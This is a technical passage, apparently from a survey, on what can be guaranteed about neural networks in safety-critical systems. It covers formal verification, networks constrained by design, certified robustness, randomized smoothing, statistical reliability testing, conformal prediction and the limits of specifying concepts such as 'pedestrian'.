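Katz and colleagues proposed externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) named requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this a year later, but the competition still accepts an "UNSAT" result without a proof.

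A checked proof would remove the need to trust the verifier's search, but the checker still has to receive the right network and the right property. Until 2026 the competition's format for writing properties had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and shared reading software, which makes it less likely that a tool will misread a property and prove the wrong one.

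## What can be guaranteed by the way a model is built?

Engineers can build a network so that its output never moves in the wrong direction, never leaves a fixed range, or never changes faster than a known rate. These guarantees hold for every input, and confirming them usually takes far less computation than the searches in the previous section. They also restrict what the network can learn, which still greatly reduces the accuracy of image classifiers.

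### Two claims to establish

A guarantee by design rests on two claims that Delseny and colleagues distinguish, namely that the constraint implies the property and that the finished model obeys the constraint. One mathematical proof of the first claim covers every model of that type, but someone has to check the second separately for each finished model.

Monotonic networks, whose output never falls when an input rises, are the simplest example. A network of any size is monotonic if every weight is zero or positive and every activation function (the nonlinear function that follows a layer) is non-decreasing. This can be proved layer by layer. When an input rises, every sum *Wx + b* in the first layer rises or stays the same. The activation function preserves this, so the same holds for each later layer and for the output. To confirm that a particular network meets the condition on weights,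 a program only has to look for negative ones.

This guarantee can hold despite rounding, which undermined some of the proofs in the previous section. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the deployed program is also monotonic, provided that it always performs its operations in the same order and that the activation function, as coded, is non-decreasing.

### A model that never underestimates

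The white paper's example is a model that must never underestimate a quantity on which safety depends. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, built such a model to replace a reference function *f* that needs too much computation or memory to run on board. They assume that *f* is non-decreasing and divide the range of inputs into boxes. At the lowest corner of each box, the network *g* must output at least the value of *f* at the highest corner. For any input *x* in the box, this gives

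*g*(*x*) ≥ *g*(lowest corner) ≥ *f*(highest corner) ≥ *f*(*x*)

The outer steps hold because *g* and *f* are both monotonic. Suppose an aircraft needs 1,000 metres to brake from 60 metres per second and 1,200 metres from 65. If the network outputs at least 1,200 metres at 60 metres per second, it cannot underestimate the distance at any speed between 60 and 65. After training, engineers check the condition at every lowest corner. If the condition fails at any of them, they enlarge the network and train it again.

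Gauffriau and colleagues used the S-shaped activation function tanh instead of ReLU, because ReLU networks with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, which never level off as an input grows.

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of a physical phenomenon in an aircraft, with six inputs. During flight, the aircraft compares the result with a threshold to decide whether to take a certain action. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but underestimated the true value in 35% of test cases. The guaranteed network never underestimated it, but its typical error was 309. Most of that increase came from the safety margin and very little from the proof. An ordinary network trained with 300 added to every target had an error of 303 and did not underestimate the value in any test case, but it had no guarantee for other inputs. With the guaranteed network,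 the aircraft takes the action less often, and only when it is safe. The researchers judged this acceptable for the application.

The method depends on *f* being monotonic, which has to be established from knowledge of the physics. The number of inputs must also be small. With ten steps per input, six inputs require a million boxes and twelve require a trillion, although larger boxes are enough where *f* changes little.

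*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same constraint, non-negative weights, to learn barrier certificates. These are functions that separate the states a controlled system can reach from the unsafe ones.

### Output layers with hard limits

A designer can also enforce a limit in the network's last operation. If a steering command must stay between −5 and 5 degrees, the output layer can compute 5 · tanh(*z*), where *z* is whatever the earlier layers produce. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, an assessor can verify the limit without examining those layers. A softmax layer turns any scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so it can divide a braking force among four wheels without exceeding the total.

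The limit can depend on the input. If a trusted formula *h*(*x*) gives the shortest braking distance that the system may report, a network that outputs *h*(*x*) + *e*<sup>*z*</sup> never reports less. When several linear limits apply at once, the layer can replace a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one by solving a small optimisation problem each time.

A hard limit still needs careful coding. Floating-point arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", that results from operations such as 0/0. Testing whether this value is larger or smaller than another number always gives "false", so a limiter that only tests whether *z* is above 5 or below −5 would let it through. A hard limit also guarantees very little about correctness, because a command to steer 5 degrees left satisfies it even when the vehicle should turn right.

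### Lipschitz-bounded networks

For an image classifier, a useful constraint is a cap on how fast the scores can change. A network *F* has Lipschitz constant *L* if

‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for all inputs *x* and *x*′.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *m* be the margin between the two highest scores. When the input moves by a distance *r*, one score can fall while the other rises, and the gap between them can shrink by at most √2 · *L* · *r*. The predicted class therefore cannot change within the radius

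*m*/(√2 · *L*)

With *m* = 0.7 and *L* = 1, the certified radius is about 0.49. A change of this size could alter one colour value of one pixel by about half its range, or all 3,072 values of a small CIFAR-10 photograph by about two levels out of 255 each. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, because *L* is already known.

Ordinary networks made of linear and ReLU layers also have a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, which grows quickly with the number of layers. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 have a bound of 1,024, and a margin of 0.7 would then certify a radius of only 0.0005. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of about 0.07 reduced it to zero.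 The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Most designs keep the constant of every layer at 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. Some add a penalty during training that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, but the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the constraint is not strict. Others compute each weight matrix from an unrestricted matrix *θ* with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(*θ* − *θ*<sup>T</sup>). Training can also start from orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

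The claim that the model obeys the constraint is easier to get wrong than the theorem. The power method, a common way to estimate how far a layer can stretch distances, approaches the true value from below. If it gives 0.9 instead of 1 for each of ten layers, the estimate of *L* is 0.35 and the certified radius is almost three times too large. Methods that approach the true value from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. Researchers found the flaws when they wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

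Standard attention layers, the central component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified training

Certified training prepares a network for verification by the methods in the previous section. For each training image, it uses interval bounds to find the worst scores that any allowed change to the image might produce. If the correct class scores between 1.2 and 2.0 and a rival class between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst-case margin is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. The image is then treated as misclassified, and the weights are adjusted until the intervals no longer overlap.

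After a network is trained with bounds, a verifier still has to prove the property of the finished network, so this is not strictly a guarantee by design. Because the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, it is unaffected when the best current methods weaken the bounds during training by mixing them with losses from ordinary attacks. Training with bounds tighter than intervals tends to give worse networks, apparently because the objective becomes harder to optimise.

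The training method makes a large difference to what a verifier can prove about a network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) started with a "teacher" network trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255, the teacher resisted a standard set of attacks on 72.4% of images. The verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so its certified accuracy was approximately zero. They then used the teacher's outputs and interval bounds to train a "student" network with the same architecture. The student resisted the attacks on 68.4% of images, and the verifier proved it robust on 65.1%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.2%, compared with 88.7% for the teacher.

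Progress on this approach may be slowing. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that well-tuned basic methods nearly match newer ones, and suggests that performance has hit a barrier on one benchmark.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate for almost any classifier without looking inside it. The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning class has probability *p*, the vote cannot change within the radius

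*σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The worst classifier has all its wrong answers on the far side of a flat boundary that the cloud is moving towards. The winning class's probability is then Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which falls to one half exactly when *r* = *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*).

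The theorem is certain, but nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample of votes and uses a lower confidence bound. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated probability. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error for each image. If 9,900 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is about 0.987, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.1. Even if all 10,000 agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is only 1.6. The classifier abstains if the bound falls below one half (*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, 2026).

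At this error rate, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each image. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a separate network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, so certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 10,000 runs of a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

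### Certified and ordinary accuracy

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods when the limit applies to total distance. Certified training usually applies the limit to each colour value separately. The table compares recent results. Those for Lipschitz networks come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

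| Method | Images | Change covered | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | Total distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network | CIFAR-10 | Total distance 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | Total distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network | ImageNet | Total distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | Each value by 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
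| Certified training | CIFAR-10 | Each value by 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Certified training | TinyImageNet | Each value by 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | Total distance 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | Total distance 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | Total distance 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | Total distance 3 | 68% | 29% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the Lipschitz network at a distance of 1, partly because it can use a large pretrained transformer. The smoothing figures are much less precise, though, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs. The 74% could easily be anywhere between 65% and 82% on the full collection.

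Models protected against larger changes lose more accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two distances, and the one for the larger distance lost 16 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Melis and colleagues' student for changes of 8/255 was 20 points less accurate than its teacher. The full loss is probably larger, because training on attacked images tends to lower the teacher's accuracy too.

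A certificate against one kind of change may give little assurance against another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 70.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Lipschitz network when the input changes by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.14. Under an attack that could change every value by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy was 21.0%. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a distance of 1.74, about twelve times the certified one, so this result does not contradict the certificate.

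### What is a pixel certificate worth?

Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, argue that robustness to small changes has little to do with safety. They say researchers study small changes because these are easy to describe mathematically. In an automatic system, nobody looks at the images, so it does not matter whether a person could notice the change. The hazards an aircraft or car meets may also be large. They further argue that a robust system can be consistently wrong, like the runway detector whose marks stay forty pixels off.

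Both points are correct. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so brightening the whole image by 5% moves it a distance of about 19, far beyond any distance in the table. Certified accuracy excludes stable errors only because the test images have labels. In service there are no labels, and a wrong answer can carry a certificate as large as a right answer's. The table does not show how often that happens.

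The same mathematics can also cover more realistic changes, which partly answers the complaint about small ones. For brightness, the system can add the same random amount to every value in the image, instead of separate noise to each. Brightness changes add up just as distances along a line do, so the smoothing formula still applies. With *σ* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers any brightening or darkening of up to 23% of the full range, as long as no values get cut off at black or white.

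Blur can be handled similarly. If strength is measured as variance, two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one blur with their combined strength, apart from effects at the edges and between pixels. Strength cannot be negative, so the random amounts of blur are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean *μ*. Extra blur of strength *b* then multiplies the share of wrong votes by at most *e*<sup>*b*/*μ*</sup>. If 99% of the votes were right before the extra blur, the majority stays right for *b* up to 3.9*μ*.

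Rotation is harder because the computer has to interpolate new pixel values, so two rotations in a row do not exactly equal a single larger one. Engineers can instead certify a series of rotated images whose certified regions overlap. If they can prove that one degree of rotation moves an image by a distance of at most 20, certificates with a radius of 1 have to be at most a tenth of a degree apart. About 100 of them then cover every angle from −5 to 5 degrees, provided that they are all for the same class. Small pixel certificates are therefore useful in combination, even though none of them describes a realistic hazard on its own.

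Random sensor noise is easier to tolerate than a change chosen by an attacker. In smoothing, *p* is the probability that the network gives the winning answer under Gaussian noise of size *σ*. With *σ* = 0.5, this noise typically moves an ImageNet image by a distance of about 194, whereas the certificate covers worst-case changes only up to a distance of 1.16. However, *p* is useful for a real sensor only if the sensor's noise resembles the noise in the test.

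*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025, cited in Hu and colleagues) extends certificates from single images to systems that combine several sensors. It covers physical changes that do not alter the correct output, such as rotation and shifting. Realistic certificates can still cover only a tiny range, such as the camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre in the verification competition. Every such method also needs a formula for the change, and nobody has an adequate one for a dirty lens or an unfamiliar type of runway.

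No formula for the change to an input solves the problem of answers that are stable but wrong. Gauffriau and colleagues avoid it in their aircraft model because they could compare the network with a reference function that defines the right answer, whereas an image classifier has only labelled examples. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe observe that practitioners who ask for robustness usually want the accuracy measured during development to continue in service. A certificate covering changes to one image cannot establish this, because it depends on how often the model will be wrong on new inputs.

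## What can statistics guarantee when no full specification exists?

Statistics can put an upper bound on how often a model will be wrong on new inputs, which the proofs in the previous two sections could not do. This does not require a full specification, because someone only has to judge whether the output was right for each test case. The guarantee is weaker than a proof, which covers every input in a set. With confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε on inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases.

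### Testing without a failure

Suppose that engineers run *n* independent tests and see no failure. If the true error rate were above ε, each test would pass with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance of passing all of them would be less than

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>

This chance is at most δ if

*n* ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the engineers need about 3/ε tests. To show that the error rate is at most 10<sup>−4</sup>, they need about 30,000 tests if none fail, or about 47,000 if one fails.

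The 95% describes the test, which a system with an error rate above ε would pass at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a system which passed has an error rate of at most ε, because that also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have very different meanings.

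The tests must also be independent. If the runway detector from the first section made no mistakes on 50,000 independent images, the formula would put its error rate below 0.006%. But if the images were 100 frames from each of 500 approaches, they would not be independent, because the detector tends to be right or wrong on all the frames from one hazy approach together. In the worst case, the engineers would have only 500 independent tests, and the limit would rise to 0.6%.

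### The limit at ultra-high reliability

The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

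They also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge could conclude from a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

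Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. The average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce it to 114 years.

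Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, they extrapolated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to test faster than real time, which works for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system gets ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

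Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, but observed that the simulator and the program that judges the outputs then become the sources of doubt. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>, although others often reported that they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for.

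### How much can prior evidence add?

Evidence from design and verification can reduce the amount of testing needed, because it gives an assessor good reason to trust the system before testing begins. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to express this trust as a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which nobody can really justify.

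Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. Zhao and colleagues used it to assess the claim that self-driving cars cause no more than *p* = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per mile, the rate for American drivers in 2013. Before any road test, the assessor has confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal *g*, set at one hundredth of *p*.

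In the worst case, the good cars are only just good enough (at *g*) and the bad ones only just too bad (slightly above *p*), because failure-free driving then takes longest to tell them apart. Bayes' theorem gives the number of miles without a death for 95% confidence:

*n* ≥ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(*p* − *g*)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. The cars need 69 million miles with θ = 90% and 476 million with θ = 10%, compared with 275 million in a classical test.

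The amount of driving the formula requires depends strongly on the prior belief. At θ = 95%, it requires no driving. For the aviation requirement, with θ = 90% and a goal a hundred times lower than 10<sup>−9</sup>, it still requires about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years. Strong prior evidence thus cuts the required hours by a factor of four, but a practical test would need a cut of several orders of magnitude. The method is more useful for modest targets, and for systems where the prior confidence has a solid source. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

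A single death sharply increases the mileage required. To support a claim of 4.12 × 10<sup>−9</sup> deaths per mile, the cars would then need to drive 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as with a flat prior. Under what is now the least favourable distribution, good cars almost never kill anyone, so even one death is unlikely if the cars are good.

The result also depends on what the failure log contains. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor whose log records failures but not whether the monitor missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

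### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound uses a model's error on the training data to give an upper limit on its error on new inputs. Training error alone is a poor guide because training picks weights that do well on those examples. The bound corrects for this by accounting for how many models training could have picked.

For one model chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on *n* independent examples by more than *t* is at most *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. With *H* possible models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most *H* times as large. Setting the result equal to δ gives a margin that holds for all of them at once:

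*t* = √(ln(*H*/δ)/(2*n*))

The table shows this margin for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Models the data could choose from | Margin added to the measured error |
|---|---|
| One, fixed beforehand | 0.55 percentage points |
| 1,000 candidates | 1.0 points |
| Every model that fits in 1,000 bytes | 24 points |
| Every 32-bit setting of 13,000 weights | 170 points |

The network in the last row is the size of one ACAS Xu network, which is tiny by current standards, and its bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. More examples shrink the margin, to 12 points for the same network if a reference table can supply ten million correct answers. Compressing the network also helps, provided the engineers choose the compression format before they see the data.

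More refined ways of counting give smaller margins, but counting alone cannot give a useful bound for a network large enough to memorise randomly assigned labels. Such a network can have no training errors and still do no better than chance on new inputs. A bound that depends only on the network's size and training error has to hold in that case too, so it is too loose to be useful even when the network has learned a real pattern.

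The first row applies to a separate test set, which gives a much better guarantee than a bound based on training wherever engineers can spare the labelled data. The second row addresses a common problem, the bias that arises when a team compares many versions of a model on the same test set and keeps the best. For 1,000 versions, the margin needed to correct this bias is only about one point.

### Conformal prediction

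Conformal prediction attaches to each output a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The underlying model can be a black box, and the guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although the sets then become large. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, which for the runway detector and 90% coverage would work as follows:

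1. Collect 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, compute a score that is larger when the output is worse, such as the distance in pixels between a mark and the true corner.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 8 pixels.
4. For each new image, draw a circle with a radius of 8 pixels around the mark.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right class. The set then contains every class whose score is at most the 90th smallest score.

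The 90th score is used because 0.9 × (99 + 1) is 90, and a result that isn't whole would be rounded up. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or less, which has probability 90%. The argument assumes nothing about the model, and assumes only that the order of the images doesn't matter.

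High coverage still needs many examples. For 99.99% coverage, the engineers need at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the prediction set must contain every possible answer to be valid. The limit on ultra-high reliability therefore applies to conformal prediction too.

The 90% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 images, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so an unlucky team could get 84%. Taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of samples.

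Second, the guarantee averages over inputs, which is harder to fix. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets can achieve 90% coverage by always containing the true label for the first group and never for the second. If the second group were approaches in fog, the pilot would have no protection on the approaches where it is most needed.

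Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously. The calibration data almost certainly contain no example exactly like the new input, so they can't rule out an exceptional answer for that input. To guarantee coverage despite any such exception, a method has to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time.

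Engineers can guarantee 90% coverage in each of fog, rain and clear weather by calibrating separately for each condition, with 99 images per group. They have to choose the groups themselves, and a group's average coverage can still hide failures in a smaller subgroup.

### TÜV Austria's functional trustworthiness

The testing company TÜV Austria has built a certification scheme around statistical testing. It set out the central idea with researchers in Linz and Hagenberg in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from the domain.

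The domain definition goes further than the operational design domain. It describes how the system will be used and what its inputs must look like, and it also specifies how to draw a random sample, so that a third party could repeat the test. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the sample was drawn. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the detector could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If half the sample is red, 80% accuracy means it gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

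The performance requirements come from the business case, legal obligations and a risk analysis. The test must then show that the system's true performance meets them, and a score above the requirement may not be enough. If the requirement is 90% accuracy, a model that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, because a model with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least as well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual threshold of 5%. The same 94% score on 200 cases would pass, because that probability drops to 3.2%.

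Schweighofer and colleagues also want the 5% to cover all the requirements together, since a system tested against many has more chances to pass one by luck. This is stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing every test, because a system that fails to meet even one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that test and therefore of getting the certificate. Repeated attempts are a more serious problem, because a supplier who can keep submitting a bad model will eventually pass.

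The auditors found that many mistakes in practice happened before anyone calculated a statistic:

- Developers put images from the same video in both the training and test sets, or processed the whole dataset before splitting it, so that information leaked from one part to the other.
- They trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but intended it for all of Europe.
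- They imitated certain operating conditions with image filters and never collected real examples.
- They used test sets that were too small, or reported accuracy without separating different kinds of error.
- They had no way to notice that the inputs had changed after deployment.

A better formula would not have prevented any of these, which is a good argument for having an outside auditor examine the data. The scheme's weak point is that the domain definition is a text, which people may read differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand it. This is sensible, but the mathematical guarantee then applies to a population whose boundaries are a matter of judgement. The scheme is also not accredited, and its certificate does not replace the assessment that the EU AI Act requires.

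### When future inputs differ from the sample

All the guarantees in this section assume that future inputs resemble the sample. How much a change in the inputs matters depends on its type. If familiar inputs only become more or less common, and no kind becomes more than twice as frequent, the error rate can at most double.

New kinds of input are worse, because the model might fail on all of them. If they make up a share ρ of future inputs, the limit on the error rate rises from ε to about ε + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem of this form for conformal prediction, where ρ is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. With ρ = 1%, coverage of 90% falls to 89% at worst, which is usually tolerable. The same change raises a limit of 10<sup>−4</sup> on the error rate to about 10<sup>−2</sup>,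 so a smaller change is enough to invalidate a stronger claim. Showing that new kinds of input make up less than 10<sup>−4</sup> of the total would take about 30,000 samples from service.

Recent methods adapt the guarantee to the new conditions, but they need either an assumption about the change or new labelled data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) preserves coverage when the mix of subpopulations changes, even when the subpopulations are unknown. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions and assumes a limit on how far the inputs in each class have moved. Its method reduced the loss of coverage on standard image datasets but produced larger prediction sets.

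Some such assumption is unavoidable without labels. If fraudsters change their methods so that a kind of transaction that used to be honest is now fraudulent, the unlabelled transactions may look the same as before. Zhou and colleagues make no assumption about the change, but they need a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of it to train a second model that predicts where the old one will fail, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. This preserves average coverage and, in their experiments, improved coverage for difficult inputs, but someone has to notice the change and label the sample first.

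Conservative Bayesian inference can carry over some of the evidence from one environment to another. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim about its safety relative to human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the first city required, because the assessor had a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city and only a comparison for the second.

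*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds the assessor's direct belief about how the new conditions compare with the old. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about the comparison.

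## What cannot be proved about a learned system?

Engineers cannot prove that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write down which images show one. More computing power would not change that. Three other limits often cited with this one are less absolute. No program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but a certifier only has to judge one system at a time. A dishonest supplier can plant a flaw that no efficient inspection will find, though researchers have proved this only under particular conditions. Language models are far too large for current verifiers, but verifiers are improving.

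### No formula for a pedestrian

Delseny and colleagues tried to define "pedestrian" using a dictionary. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and each further definition replaces one vague word with another. Every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters more in machine learning because the system receives an array of brightness values, which no dictionary definition refers to.

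A verifier needs an exact definition of the inputs a proof should cover. For a pedestrian detector, these would be all images that contain a pedestrian, but that set has no exact definition. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from one image that a person has labelled, so they cover only images close to it. To cover more, engineers have to replace the missing definition with something they can write down, and every replacement relies on an assumption.

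A simulator is the most direct replacement. A program *r* draws an image from a list of scene parameters *s*, such as the pedestrian's position, height and clothing. The engineers know where the pedestrian is because they put it there, so they can state a precise property of the detector *f*:

*f*(*r*(*s*)) reports a pedestrian for every *s* in *S*

The assumption is that real pedestrians look to the camera like the ones that *r* draws, and that *S* includes every relevant scene.

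A generative model can replace *r*. This network, trained on real photographs, turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Together with the detector, it forms a larger network that a verifier can treat like any other. The proof then depends on whether the generative model can produce every kind of pedestrian. If the photographs included nobody in a wheelchair, the generated images probably won't either, and the proof will leave out the same people the dictionary did.

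Engineers can also learn the specification from data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes specifications written in logic whose terms get their meaning from neural networks. A proof against such a specification shows that the system agrees with a second network, which may be wrong. Another method uses people's behaviour to infer a function that scores outcomes. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are consistent with more than one such function. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer it slightly or strongly, and the difference matters when getting the tea involves a risk. Small mistakes in a specification also become more serious when a capable system optimises for it, because the system may favour the cases that the specification scores wrongly.

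The behaviour of the whole vehicle is sometimes easier to specify than that of its pedestrian detector. "The car never hits a person" can be defined using positions and speeds, without referring to pixels. Suppose a car needs 35 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that it stops in time if the detector reports every pedestrian while the car is still at least 40 metres away. But only testing can support that condition, so the guarantee for the car is no stronger than the statistical evidence for the detector.

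Delseny and colleagues accept that the training data may be the only specification for some functions. They point out that the data can then introduce unintended behaviour, and they leave open how a team should find such behaviour and decide what to accept. This problem does not arise for functions with an exact reference, such as the aircraft model that Gauffriau and colleagues replaced with a monotonic network.

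### No program can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker *H* could do this. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, running forever if *H* predicts that it will stop and stopping if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* would be wrong about *D*, so no such checker exists.

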